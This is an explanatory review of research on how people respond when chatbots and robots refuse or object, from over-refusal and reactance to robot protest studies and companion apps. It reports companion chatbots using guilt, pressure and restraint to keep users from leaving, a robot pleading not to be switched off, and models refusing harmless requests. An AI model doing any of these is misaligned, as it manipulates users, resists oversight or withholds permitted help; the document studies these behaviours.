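# How users react when a chatbot refuses or complains, and what they then get it to produce

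## What can happen after a chatbot says no

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to write replies to what people type. Their makers train them to refuse some requests, such as help with a weapon. Models also decline some stories, jokes and medical questions, and they occasionally refuse harmless requests, an error researchers call over-refusal. Most research on refusals examines which requests models decline and whether they should, with much less attention to how users react. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, puts chatbot traffic at hundreds of millions of conversations a day and points out that nobody had measured how many users of any publicly available model give up after a refusal.

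A person makes a request and the model replies. The person has some feeling about the reply, or not much of one, and then sends another message or stops. They end up with what they requested, a weaker version of it, or nothing. Most studies measure only one or two of these steps, and a result about one step doesn't show what happens at the next. For example, a furious user may leave, while a calm one may ask five more times.

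A refusal is a reply in which the model declines all or part of a request. A complaint is a reply in which a machine says that it objects to, dislikes or is distressed by a request or its treatment, whether or not it feels any distress. A single reply can be both, but a model can also complain and still do everything it was asked. A complaint gives the person a reason to stop only if they care about the machine, or at least about its opinion. Persistence means asking again for what the model has declined to give, so it only makes sense when the model withheld something.

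Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, collected 3,200 replies from 16 models and found that a reply's wording often doesn't match its content. A reply may open with a refusal and then supply the material, or open with agreement and then leave it out. They therefore classified each reply by what it provided.

### One request, four replies

In an invented case, Dana asks a chatbot for a cruel poem about the partner who left her in the spring. She gives it his name and mentions his failed restaurant and his habit of crying at films. She doesn't tell it that she plans to read the poem to a friend and then delete it.

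The model might give a direct refusal, a single line saying that it can't help, with no reason or alternative. It might explain that it is declining because the poem would humiliate a real man who might one day read it. It might say that it finds requests to hurt people distressing and wishes she hadn't asked, and then write the poem. Or it might give partial compliance, a reply that stays on the subject but leaves out the usable details, often without saying so. Here that would be twelve mild lines about heartbreak, with no name, no restaurant and no films.

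Dana can drop the request and talk about something else, leave, ask for less, repeat herself, or insult the model. This is what each move could get her:

| Reply | Drop it | Leave | Ask for less | Repeat | Insult |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct refusal | No poem | No poem here, though another chatbot may write one | Perhaps an angry poem, but she has to guess what would be acceptable | Another refusal, or the poem | Another refusal, an apology, or the poem |
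| Explained refusal | No poem, and she knows why | No poem, and perhaps second thoughts about wanting one | A poem about an unnamed man, which meets the objection | Another refusal, or the poem if her plan to delete it changes the answer | An argument about the reason |
| Complaint, with the poem | She has the poem, used or unused | She has the poem | A gentler version | A crueller version, or another complaint | More complaint, which may be what she is after |
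| Partial compliance | A mild poem | A mild poem | Hardly arises, since she already has less | The missing details, or more mild lines | A sharper poem, an apology, or an open refusal |

Re-engagement, a common measure, counts any message the user sends after the model's reply. Kireyev counts even an empty one. The measure therefore groups users who drop the request with users who repeat it, though these are very different reactions. Dana has re-engaged whether she asks for a soup recipe or calls the model a useless prude. A partial answer causes a different difficulty, because she may think the mild poem is the best the model can do and never notice a refusal to react to.

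### What the person might feel

Reactance is the irritation people feel when something restricts their freedom, and the urge to restore it. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the idea in 1966. The handbook chapter *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026) sets out its two starting assumptions: people believe that they are free to do certain things, and they are often motivated to regain one of those freedoms when something threatens or removes it. A behaviour counts as a freedom only if the person knows about it and feels able to carry it out. So a user who got a cruel poem from a chatbot last week should feel more reactance at a refusal than one who never expected it to write such poems.

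The strength of the reaction also varies with how important the restricted freedom is and how much it is threatened, according to the encyclopedia entry *Reactance Theory*. The handbook chapter adds that messages using "must" and "should" provoke more reactance than those using "perhaps" and "maybe".

People respond to reactance in different ways. They may do the forbidden thing, as when underage American students drank more after the legal drinking age rose from 18 to 21. They may also turn hostile towards whoever imposed the limit, and they often find the forbidden thing more attractive. But if their attempts to restore the freedom keep failing, they may stop feeling reactance and feel defeated instead, according to Rosenberg and colleagues. Reactance can therefore lead to Dana's second request, her insult and, after several refusals, her giving up. She could also restore the freedom without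 a quarrel by opening a rival chatbot.

Reactance is hard to observe from the outside. Early researchers inferred it from behaviour, and later ones measured it by asking people about their anger and negative thoughts. A repeated request on its own is weak evidence of reactance, since a calm person would also try again when the first attempt may have failed by chance.

Guilt is the discomfort of believing that one has done wrong, usually to somebody. A complaint can make a user feel guilty in a way that a bare "I can't help with that" does not. The simplest result is that Dana apologises and stops. She can also get rid of the guilt by deciding that there is no victim, and she may angrily tell the chatbot that it is software, has no feelings and should write the poem. Guilt can also turn into reactance. Rosenberg and colleagues mention that even a favour can arouse reactance when people feel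 pressed to return it. A complaint that appeals to the user's conscience might have the same effect, though this is an extrapolation from dealings between people.

Empathy means feeling, or at least noticing, what someone else seems to feel. The explained refusal encourages Dana to empathize with her former partner, who might read the poem, while the complaint encourages her to empathize with the model. Either could make her stop. But a sympathetic user may also stay to reassure the model, ask what is wrong, and then repeat the request more kindly, which is still persistence even if the tone doesn't seem pushy.

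A refusal can also make users feel misjudged. Li and colleagues analyze this using "face", a term from linguistics and sociology for the self-image that a person claims in front of others. A refusal threatens face by rejecting a request the person thought was acceptable and by blocking what they were trying to do. The blame falls on the model if it cites inability, on the company's rules if it cites policy, and on the user if it cites ethics. Across the 16 models, all given the same 200 harmful prompts, 70% of refusals cited ethics, 6% cited policy and 1% cited inability, while the rest gave no reason.

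Dana, who was going to delete the poem, hears that she is a bully. She might go quiet out of shame, or she might want to correct the record, most naturally by explaining herself and asking again. Some replies in the collection went further than disapproval. When asked about injuring someone with a knife, one model suggested a mental health professional in case the user was having thoughts of harming others. Li and colleagues suspect that such concern can provoke people to contest the refusal, but they analysed only the models' text, so the effect on users is a hypothesis. A classifier had also labelled all their prompts unsafe, and models may give fewer moral reasons when refusing borderline requests like Dana's.

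### Why models refuse, and why they don't do it every time

Makers usually build a chatbot in stages, described briefly in *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024). The model first learns to predict text. Its makers then fine-tune it on examples of instructions with good answers. Many add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and further training shifts it towards the ones they prefer. When the examples and judgments favour declining harmful requests, the trained model tends to decline them. Some services also run a separate safety filter. In Li and colleagues' test, such a filter blocked 2% of the exchanges before any answer from the model arrived.

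A tendency to refuse is less rigid than a list of banned topics, and chance makes it even less so. At each step the model assigns probabilities to the possible next fragments of text, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws less likely fragments. The opening words drawn usually determine whether the model refuses ("I can't") or writes the requested poem ("Here is").

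*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often a model's response to the same harmful prompt changes between runs. Larsen ran 876 prompts on four small open models, using every combination of four temperatures and five random seeds, the numbers that start off the random draw. Another model labelled each of the 20 replies per prompt as a refusal, partial answer or full answer. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label. Even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely fragment, 5% to 12% did, partly because of rounding differences in the hardware and partly because of inconsistent labelling. At temperature 1.0, the range was 13% to 24%. Labels varied most for requests for copyrighted text and hardly at all for requests about self-harm.

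Those percentages come from testing models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, using prompts from safety tests. The phenomenon also occurs in ordinary use. Kireyev found hundreds of pairs of near-identical opening messages in real conversation logs, some identical word for word, where the same model refused one user and answered the other.

This makes it hard to tell whether the user's behaviour caused the result. Suppose ten people insult the model after a refusal and two of them then get what they wanted. Those two successes are very weak evidence that insults work unless we know how many people get the same thing by asking again politely. A second request also differs from the first because the model now processes its own earlier refusal as part of the conversation, which can make it more or less likely to comply.

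### Where the evidence comes from

Much of what researchers know about real users comes from three public sources. One is Chatbot Arena, a website where a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models side by side, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, counted about 240,000 votes by January 2024, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports more than 3 million for the site under its later name, LMArena.

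LMSYS-Chat-1M is a log of one million real conversations between people and 25 models, which the same website collected between April and August 2023. It contains no votes, and Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, warn that most of the users were hobbyists and researchers trying out new models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) goes further and calls the conversations evaluation sessions. Someone who came to find a model's limits will push against a refusal for reasons unrelated to irritation.

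WildChat contains about a million conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models from April 2023 to May 2024. Zhao and colleagues offered people free access to the models in exchange for permission to collect and share the transcripts.

Both logs are old by the standards of the field, and the wording of their refusals seems dated too. Li and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals. By early 2026 the figure was between 0 and 4%.

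Ratings are the closest measure of how users feel about a refusal. Researchers show people a reply and ask how frustrating or useful it seems. They can learn something about the reply's wording this way, but little about what people would do next, especially if those people didn't make the request themselves. In Arena, visitors vote between two replies. When one model declines a request, the other may answer it in full on the same screen, leaving the visitor no reason to persist.

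Chat logs record the user's next message and the final output, but they don't show how the user felt. A user who stops writing may be ashamed, satisfied or busy with something else. Users who get refusals also ask for different things from users who don't, so comparing the two groups directly is misleading. Kireyev's solution is to compare users who sent nearly the same prompt and happened to get different replies.

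*Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) divides the experience of refusal into five stages, starting with the expectations that people bring to the chatbot. The stages are based on 16 interviews with users and mental health professionals. Interviews can cover what happened before the request and after the person closed the chat, but they rely on memory, and 16 people cannot show how common any reaction is.

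Experiments give the best evidence on cause. If researchers assign the replies at random, a difference in what people do next comes from the reply and not from the kind of person who received it. The task is usually artificial, though, so participants have little at stake and can shrug off a refusal that would have annoyed Dana. A company could run the experiment on its own customers, but, as Kireyev points out, it would have to answer risky requests on purpose, and firms that rent a model from another company can't control its refusals.

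## Robots that object to an order

About ten years before ChatGPT appeared, robotics laboratories began to study what people do when a robot objects to an order. The robots followed scripts and understood very little, but each participant still had to decide on the spot how to respond to the objection.

### The red tower

Briggs and Scheutz, in *How Robots Can Affect Human Behavior*, describe three experiments with 47 students at Tufts University. Each student read that they would test how well a robot understood spoken commands by telling it to knock down three towers of aluminium cans, one red, one yellow and one blue. They also read that knocking down one tower counted as success, but that more would be better.

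The robot was a Nao, a small humanoid. While the experimenter was out of the room, supposedly checking a microphone, the robot put the last can on the red tower, raised its arms and cheered. It told the student that the tower had taken a long time to build and that it was very proud of the result. The experimenter came back, carried the robot to the middle of the room, and left again to operate it secretly by remote control.

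The robot always obeyed orders to knock down the blue and yellow towers. When a student in the protest condition first ordered it to knock down the red one, it said, "Look, I just built the red tower!" and stayed where it was. At the second order, it said it had worked really hard on the tower. At the third, it said, "Please, no!", knelt, put its head in its hand and made sobbing noises. At the fourth, it walked slowly to the tower with its head down, knocked it over and sobbed again as the cans fell. If a student sent it to another tower late in this sequence and then ordered it back to the red one, it refused at least once more.

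In the first experiment, all ten students whose robot never protested knocked down the red tower. Of the ten whose robot protested, six did. Briggs and Scheutz report a p-value of 0.043 for this difference, but they used a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the direction they expected. A two-sided test on the same numbers gives 0.087, so the first experiment is weak evidence by itself.

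They then tested 13 more students with the protesting robot, and eight spared the tower. One of those eight never tried to topple it and so never heard the protest, according to a footnote in the first report of this work, Briggs and Scheutz's *Investigating the effects of robotic displays of protest and distress*. (The later paper's discussion implies seven, not eight.) In the third experiment, a second Nao watched the first one build the tower, then took the student's orders and protested on the builder's behalf. Seven of 14 students spared the tower, so it seemed to matter little whether the protesting robot had built it.

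Under the script, students had to give the order at least four times to get the red tower toppled despite the robot's protests, the last time after watching the robot kneel and sob. By the main counts, 18 of 37 students did so. The researchers also recorded how far the others went before stopping, but they give no breakdown, so a student who spared the tower may have given anywhere from one to three orders.

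Some students tried to negotiate, even though their instruction sheet listed only four commands the robot would understand. One told it to knock down the tower and then rebuild it, and another offered to help rebuild it. A third, who had stopped asking the robot to knock down the red tower, put the fallen yellow tower back up in front of it, hoping the robot would walk through both.

The protest made people uncomfortable. In the first experiment, students rated how comfortable they felt ordering the robot to knock down the red tower, from 1 for very uncomfortable to 9 for very comfortable. The average was 8.5 without the protest and 5.0 with it. One student admitted to being "marginally more susceptible to robotic emotional manipulation than I had expected". Plenty of people felt bad and gave the fourth order anyway. Among the students who heard the protest, those who went ahead reported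 about as much discomfort as those who stopped, though the groups were small and the question was crude, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

Students who went ahead found the robot more annoying than those who spared the tower, though their average rating was still low (3.4 on a nine-point scale, against 1.6). Their annoyance may have resulted from persisting, rather than driving them to persist through reactance, because they gave the ratings afterwards and had sat through more protests than anyone who stopped early.

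A few reactions seemed to show curiosity rather than guilt or irritation. Asked what they would do differently next time, one student in the third experiment wanted to knock the red tower down first and "see her mood" while the others fell. People who find a robot's complaints interesting may well provoke more of them.

### A plainer robot and a written protest

Two follow-ups changed the robot's looks and its voice. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks*, Briggs, Gessell and colleagues had 13 students command a humanoid Nao and 14 command a wheeled iRobot Create, built up to about the Nao's size. In both groups, the robot protested on behalf of a Nao that had built the tower. Four of the 13 students commanding the Nao spared the tower, as did three of the 14 commanding the Create, which is no real difference.

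Six of those seven explained why they stopped. Five mentioned the robot's distress or their own unease, and one of them wrote of feeling "too guilty". The sixth stopped because they had concluded that the robot would never knock the tower down, but the results don't distinguish this student from the other five.

Students' views of the robot's job predicted what they did in this study, but their views of it as a mind didn't. Asked on a nine-point scale whether the robot was "supposed to" topple the red tower, those who had it do so averaged 7.7, against 3.9 for those who spared the tower. They answered afterward, so some may have been justifying themselves. About half of the students took "supposed to" to mean that someone had designed or programmed the robot to obey. Many people presumably think of chatbots similarly, and may see an objection more as a fault than as a reason to stop.

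*When Robots Object*, by Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz, describes the study that most resembles a chatbot exchange. The Nao robot spoke its protests aloud to 21 students. For another 21, the same words appeared on a laptop in the room after a beep, with a crying emoticon in place of the sobs. Eight students spared the tower after the spoken protest and 11 after the written one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper suggests that speech is probably slightly more effective, but its counts favor text.

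Here are the results of the whole series:

| What the student met | Left the red tower standing |
| --- | --- |
| No protest | 0 of 10 |
| Builder protests aloud, first experiment | 4 of 10 |
| Builder protests aloud, second experiment | 8 of 13 |
| Second humanoid protests for the builder | 7 of 14 |
| Second humanoid again, appearance study | 4 of 13 |
| Wheeled robot protests for the builder | 3 of 14 |
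| Builder protests aloud, text study | 8 of 21 |
| Builder protests in writing, text study | 11 of 21 |

In total, 45 of 106 students (42%) spared the tower when a robot protested. The two "second humanoid" rows come from practically the same set-up, yet the share was 50% in one and 31% in the other, so results from groups this small can vary a lot. Only ten people were tested without a protest, and all ten knocked the tower down. If four in ten students would have left it alone anyway, the chance of that result would be below 1%. The protest very likely did change what people did, but these studies are too small to show which part of it mattered.

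They also lack an important comparison because, as Briggs and colleagues acknowledge, no group met a robot that refused without giving a reason. The students may have responded to the robot's argument, its distress, or its failure to move. Their comments give a hint. Of the six who explained why they spared the tower after a spoken protest, four cited the robot's emotional display. After the written protest, 10 of 11 cited its reluctance, and only one mentioned its crying posture.

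In the text study, 29 of the 42 students sent the robot to a different tower at some point after it protested, which looks like dropping the request. But 13 of them later came back and had it knock the red tower down. A researcher who reads only a user's first message after a chatbot's refusal could likewise mistake a change of subject for giving up, even if the user later returns to the request.

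### Switching off a robot that pleads

For three orders, the tower robot did not do what people wanted, so its protest was both a refusal and a complaint. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) tested something closer to a complaint alone. Eighty-nine people took part, mostly students, but technical problems reduced the number analyzed to 85. Each spent about ten minutes with a Nao robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The robot joked and talked about itself with some participants and kept strictly to the task with others.

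The experimenter then announced over a loudspeaker that saving the data would take a while and that participants could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot cried out, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared. The button worked regardless of what the robot said.

Horstmann and colleagues randomly assigned people to hear a robot beg not to be switched off or to hear no plea. Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the plea left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who didn't. That is a large effect for a two-sentence plea, but the other 30 people who heard it (70%) still tried to switch the robot off.

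Those 30 waited 10.0 seconds on average before reaching for the button, compared with 4.7 seconds for people who heard no plea. Nearly all of the extra delay came from participants whose robot had been strictly businesslike. They waited 14.4 seconds, while those with the joking robot waited 6.2, barely longer than without a plea. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that an emotional outburst from a machine that had shown no emotion puzzled people, who needed time to make sense of it. If so, hesitation is a poor measure of sympathy, because it may partly reflect surprise, which would wear off if a chatbot complained every day.

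The 14 people who left the robot on, including the one who had heard no plea, could give more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for it and six didn't want to act against its will. Three said they had a free choice, two wondered whether they could keep interacting with it, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised by its behaviour. Most of these answers, but not all, express guilt or empathy.

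Making the robot friendlier had no significant effect on whether people switched it off. Participants liked the joking robot more, and those who liked it more reported more stress afterwards. Among people with strongly negative attitudes to robots, the plea didn't noticeably change how long they waited before switching it off. As with the tower, people's discomfort poorly predicted what they did.

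### When an experimenter insists

*Exploring the abuse of robots* (Bartneck and Hu, 2008) describes a much harsher experiment, which found no limit to the electric shocks people would give a robot. It followed Stanley Milgram's obedience research, in which an experimenter told participants to shock another person for mistakes in a word-learning task. That person was an actor, and the shocks were fake. Bartneck and Hu replaced the actor with a robot that had an expressive face, shook its arms harder as the voltage rose, and said things such as "My circuits cannot handle the voltage" and "I refuse to go on with the experiment". Participants had to raise the shock by 15 volts each time, up to 450.

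All 20 participants in Bartneck and Hu's experiment went to 450 volts, compared with 40% in the version of Milgram's experiment that they copied. The participants showed compassion for the robot, but those who wanted to stop continued when the experimenter urged them to. Bartneck and Hu don't report how many needed urging.

Participants may have continued out of deference to the experimenter rather than indifference to the robot's protests. The experimenter sat in the room, had told them in advance to carry on even if the robot refused, and urged those who hesitated to continue, up to three times. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it had no group without an experimenter and none with a silent robot. In the tower experiments, nobody pushed the students to continue, and a good number stopped.

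Bartneck and Hu also asked 25 students to "kill" a small crawling robot with a hammer, on the pretext that it might otherwise pass on its inferior genes. Horstmann and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that all of the students did it. But the robot never objected, and a camera fault left most of the recordings without sound, so nobody could measure how much encouragement the students needed. People in such studies often have the experiment in mind. In *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, where researchers told participants to strike a robot and then excused them from doing it, one participant explained that "the experiment needs to be done".

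### Pity that costs something

In doctoral research at Radboud University, Marieke Wieringa gave people a reason to mistreat a robot. They could do a boring task or shake the robot, and the longer they shook it, the less of the task they had to do. Most people readily shook a silent robot, but when it made pitiful sounds, most chose the boring task. Radboud University described the test in *Can you feel sorry for a robot?*, published shortly before Wieringa defended her thesis in November 2024.

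This is the best evidence here that a complaint can outweigh something a person wants. However, the university's account gives no participant numbers or percentages, so it is unclear how large "most" was. Heeding the complaint also meant putting up with only some tedium. Wieringa worries about the commercial use of such displays, for example in a virtual pet that owners must pay to feed, and wants governments to regulate when robots and chatbots may express emotions.

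People can also feel for a machine that exists only as text. In *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), 244 people labelled pictures online with a chatbot's help. The chatbot gave correct labels for the first 12 pictures and wrong ones for the last eight. It then apologised, explained its mistakes and promised to do better. The researchers varied whether the chatbot had a human-like identity, how much emotion it expressed in words, and whether it used non-verbal cues such as emoticons.

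Participants were more inclined to help and comfort the chatbot when it had a human identity or used emotional wording, partly because they felt more empathy for it. The third feature increased only their inclination to comfort it. Every version apologised and explained itself, so the experiment can't show whether explaining helps. The chatbot also wasn't refusing anything. Participants were kind to it after a task was over, which is much easier than giving up something they had asked for.

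### From robots to chatbots

A chatbot can't kneel or sob, but this may matter less than one would expect. The written protest did at least as well as the spoken one, and Li, Zhu and colleagues evoked empathy with text and pictures on a screen. But the students who read the robot's words on a laptop could still see it in front of them with its head in its hands. The comparison between the humanoid and the wheeled robot had 27 participants, too few to rule out even a large effect of appearance. Both robots also had bodies, so the comparison didn't test the effect of having none.

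The effect of the experimenter's presence is harder to judge because it could push people either way. In the Milgram version it pushed them to continue. In the switching-off study, participants knew they were being filmed, and some may have left the robot on to avoid looking callous. Others may have switched it off because they took the announcement as an instruction. When asked whether the announcement had sounded like a request or a free choice, participants gave answers that averaged almost exactly the middle of the scale. It isn't clear whether someone alone with a chatbot at home, with nobody to obey or impress, would be kinder or less kind than a laboratory participant.

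Chatbot users can also try again as often as they like, with almost no effort. The students in the tower experiments could not know that the fourth order would work, and at least one stopped because further orders seemed futile. A regular chatbot user may have learned that asking again sometimes works, and can also start a new conversation without the earlier complaint. Horstmann's participants heard only one plea, and most had never dealt with such a robot before. Briggs and Scheutz suggest that people might be more reluctant to upset a robot they expected to meet again. But if a chatbot objects often, users seem at least as likely to get used to its objections.

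The biggest difference is probably what the person stands to gain. Participants gained nothing by toppling the red tower or switching the Nao off. Briggs and Scheutz found it hard to imagine many students sparing the tower if they had been paid well to topple all three. Dana, by contrast, wants her cruel poem. If the chatbot complains and withholds it, she has a reason to insist that the students lacked, so the 42% who spared the tower is more likely too high than too low as an estimate of how many people like her would back down. If it complains and writes the poem anyway, the complaint can only affect what she asks for next. None of the robot studies tested that combination.

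There doesn't seem to be a published experiment in which a language model objects to a person's request and the researchers record what the person does next. The closest is *Polite But Boring?* (2026), in which a chatbot challenged people's decisions. One participant found it "strange they were questioning my decision not to vote", and another complained that the chatbot wasn't doing as asked. Some called it rude or snarky, and one said it felt like a comedy routine. Some felt guilty, which made them uncomfortable but didn't make them reconsider. These reactions sound a lot like reactance, but they are comments about how the exchange felt, and questioning people's life choices may well irritate them more than objecting to writing a poem. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined real replies to companion apps that plead with users to stay and found many of them polite, but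 those users were trying to leave and wanted nothing more from the chatbot.

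## Companion chatbots that protest when the user says goodbye

Companion apps are chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner, and some object when the user tries to leave. Goodbyes are convenient for studying complaints because the user didn't plan to send any messages after saying goodbye.

According to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), 11% to 20% of users said goodbye before they stopped chatting, depending on the set of conversations, and on some apps more than half did so after longer chats. An app that earns money from users' time thus gets notice before they leave. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues studied how apps respond in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, which combines an audit of six apps with three experiments.

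### How six apps answered a farewell

Researchers, not ordinary users, sent the farewells in the audit. OpenAI's GPT-4o first played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion. The researchers then sent a stock line such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the app's reply. They did this 200 times on each app, and two researchers sorted the 1,200 replies by hand.

PolyBuzz used an emotional tactic to keep the user from leaving in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did. The study's main result, 37%, is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish would lower it to 31%.

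The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six types:

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Hurt at being abandoned | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressure to answer | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| A hook | The companion mentions a selfie and offers to show it | 16% |
| Restraint | The companion grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going" | 13% |
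| Ignoring the goodbye | The companion carries on with the conversation | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used two tactics. The hurt reply is clearly a complaint, and the restraining reply objects to the user leaving, but the hook offers a reason to stay without objecting.

The audit doesn't show whether anyone designed the apps to do this. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers chatted with popular characters. Users write many of the characters on Character.ai, so a possessive reply may come from a character that somebody wrote to be possessive. Replika's companion is the company's own product, so that explanation is harder to apply to its 31%.

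### Fifteen minutes with Jessie

For the first experiment, the researchers recruited people online and analysed the results of 1,161 of them. Each person chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion chatbot the researchers had built on GPT-4. A pop-up then told them to choose and send one of three farewells.

The researchers randomly assigned people to six groups of about 200, and Jessie answered each group's goodbye differently. One group got a neutral reply wishing them a calm and peaceful day. The other five each got a line based on a different tactic from the audit, with only ignoring the farewell left out. The hook was "before you go, I want to say one more thing". A button for ending the conversation then appeared, and people could click it or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. The researchers paid a small bonus for extra minutes but didn't mention it beforehand, so it couldn't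 have influenced anyone's decision to stay.

After the neutral goodbye, people sent 0.2 more messages on average, wrote 2.5 words and took 16 seconds to leave. The table shows how much each of the other replies added to that:

| Jessie's reply | Extra messages | Extra words | Extra seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hook | 3.4 | 15 | 82 |
| Restraint | 1.4 | 14 | 47 |
| Pressure to answer | 1.2 | 11 | 39 |
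| Leaving too soon | 0.8 | 8 | 27 |
| Hurt at being abandoned | 0.7 | 7 | 26 |

All of these differences are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they are small in absolute terms. The Harvard Gazette reports that engagement after a goodbye rose up to 14-fold, but that figure is for messages after the hook and starts from a base of nearly zero. People in the hook group wrote about 17 words in total and left after a minute and a half, with most of their ten minutes unused.

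The hurt reply, the clearest complaint of the five, added the least. Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, a podcast that includes an interview with De Freitas, says that people often notice guilt and coercion and become guarded, whereas curiosity doesn't put them on guard. That fits the top and bottom rows of the table but not the second. Grabbing someone's arm is openly coercive, yet it held people longer than the mild "You're leaving already?"

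Some of the differences probably arose because the neutral goodbye closed the conversation, while the other replies left it open. The hook also promised something that people could only get by writing back. No group received a friendly question without pressure, such as what they were doing that evening, which might have drawn an extra message too. Jessie also kept pleading with at least one person who wrote back, which gave that person more to answer.

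### Anger, curiosity and good manners

After the chat, participants rated how they had felt on reading Jessie's reply to their farewell, answering three questions about each of four feelings on 100-point scales. The anger questions were about feeling angry, aggravated or mad. The curiosity questions were about wanting to find out what Jessie would say next, and the guilt questions were about feeling remorse or wanting to apologise for trying to leave. The enjoyment questions were about whether continuing the conversation seemed fun or pleasant.

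The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, a statistical test of whether a feeling could account for part of an effect. The reply has to change the feeling, compared with the neutral goodbye, and, after allowing for the other three feelings, people with more of that feeling have to send more messages.

Anger accounted for some of the extra messages and words after all five manipulative replies, but for none of the extra time. This would fit annoyed people sending a quick retort and leaving, a form of reactance. Curiosity accounted for some of the extra messages, words and time after the hook, but it reduced engagement after the hurt reply, perhaps because the neediness put people off. Neither guilt nor enjoyment accounted for any of the increase.

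The evidence that anger kept people talking is weaker than the evidence that the replies did, because the researchers assigned the replies at random but couldn't assign feelings that way. Participants rated their anger afterwards, like the annoyed students in the red-tower experiments, so arguing with Jessie may have caused some of it.

The messages give a better idea of why people stayed. The researchers sampled 250 conversations in which the person wrote at least once more, 50 for each tactic, and sorted them into categories that could overlap. In 75% of the conversations, the person repeated that they were leaving, which still counts as re-engagement. The person responded politely in 43%, showed curiosity in 31%, and pushed back or expressed discomfort in 15%.

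Everyone in the hook group's sample was curious, with typical answers like "Sure what is it?" The restraining reply was received worst, with a third of those who answered it reacting negatively. One asked, "Are you threatening me?" About a fifth of those who answered the hurt reply also reacted negatively, including one who told Jessie that it was going to "stop existing lol". Others were kind. One answered repeated pleas with "You have been more than enough" and told Jessie to take care. Another, whom Jessie had just grabbed by the arm, offered to come back after 8 p.m.

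The study presents anger and curiosity as the two reasons people stayed, but in this sample polite answers outnumbered hostile ones by almost three to one. Even after the restraining reply, 43% of answers were polite and 33% were negative. None of the four scales measured politeness, so the mediation analysis could not have detected its effect. Politeness differs from guilt, since people can say goodbye to a machine out of habit without feeling guilty. Politeness was probably at least as common a reason for writing back as anger.

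A second experiment, with 1,160 people, tested whether the hook's effect depends on rapport. Participants chatted with Jessie for 5 or 15 minutes and then got either the hook or the neutral goodbye. The hook was equally effective after the short and long chats. It raised curiosity from about 51 points to 68 but left enjoyment at about 57, so greater enjoyment doesn't explain why people stayed. In an April 2026 summary of *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas adds that people who perceive an intent to manipulate are less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity.

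### What it may cost the company

A tactic that keeps users chatting for another minute could still make them quit the app later. In the third experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange on an invented app called Companiona, in which the user says goodbye and the companion replies. They then rated, out of 100, how much they would want to stop using the app and how likely they would be to criticise it to others.

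The wish to quit averaged 46 after a neutral reply, 60 after the pressure to answer, 70 after the hurt reply and 74 after the restraint. The intention to criticise the app rose in the same order, from 35 to 52, 62 and 67. After the hurt and restraining replies, people were also more inclined to think the company deserved to be sued, though even the restraint scored only 37. The hook and "You're leaving already?" made no clear difference to any of the three ratings.

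The hurt reply therefore serves a company poorly, since it produced the fewest extra messages and did nearly the most harm to the company. The hook produced the most messages and did no visible harm. De Freitas tells Karpas that people are "not very good at detecting" this sort of manipulation, and worries that the tactics people don't notice will be the ones that survive. His own data are a little more encouraging, because participants did rate the hook as more manipulative than the neutral reply, although they didn't hold it against the company.

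These are stated intentions about an app that nobody had used. The neutral reply was a rather curt "Okay. That's all for now", and it still scored 46 for wanting to quit, so only the differences between replies mean much. There were also real complaints. After the first experiment, a participant posted a screenshot of Jessie's farewell on Reddit, where others called the chatbot clingy, whiny or possessive. One said it was like an ex-girlfriend who had threatened suicide.

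### Users with something to lose

The researchers expected little guilt because people mostly feel guilty towards those they are close to, and fifteen minutes is not long enough to become attached to Jessie. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) studied people who were much closer to their chatbots. They interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with one, lasting from a month to two years. Most of them also shared excerpts from their chats.

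These users did feel responsible for their companions. One woman's companion kept asking whether she truly loved him, and she kept swearing that she did. Another woman had decided to delete her app once an exam was over. The farewell conversation made her "second-guess everything", but she ended the relationship anyway. When she logged in again several years later for the study, the companion told her it had missed her.

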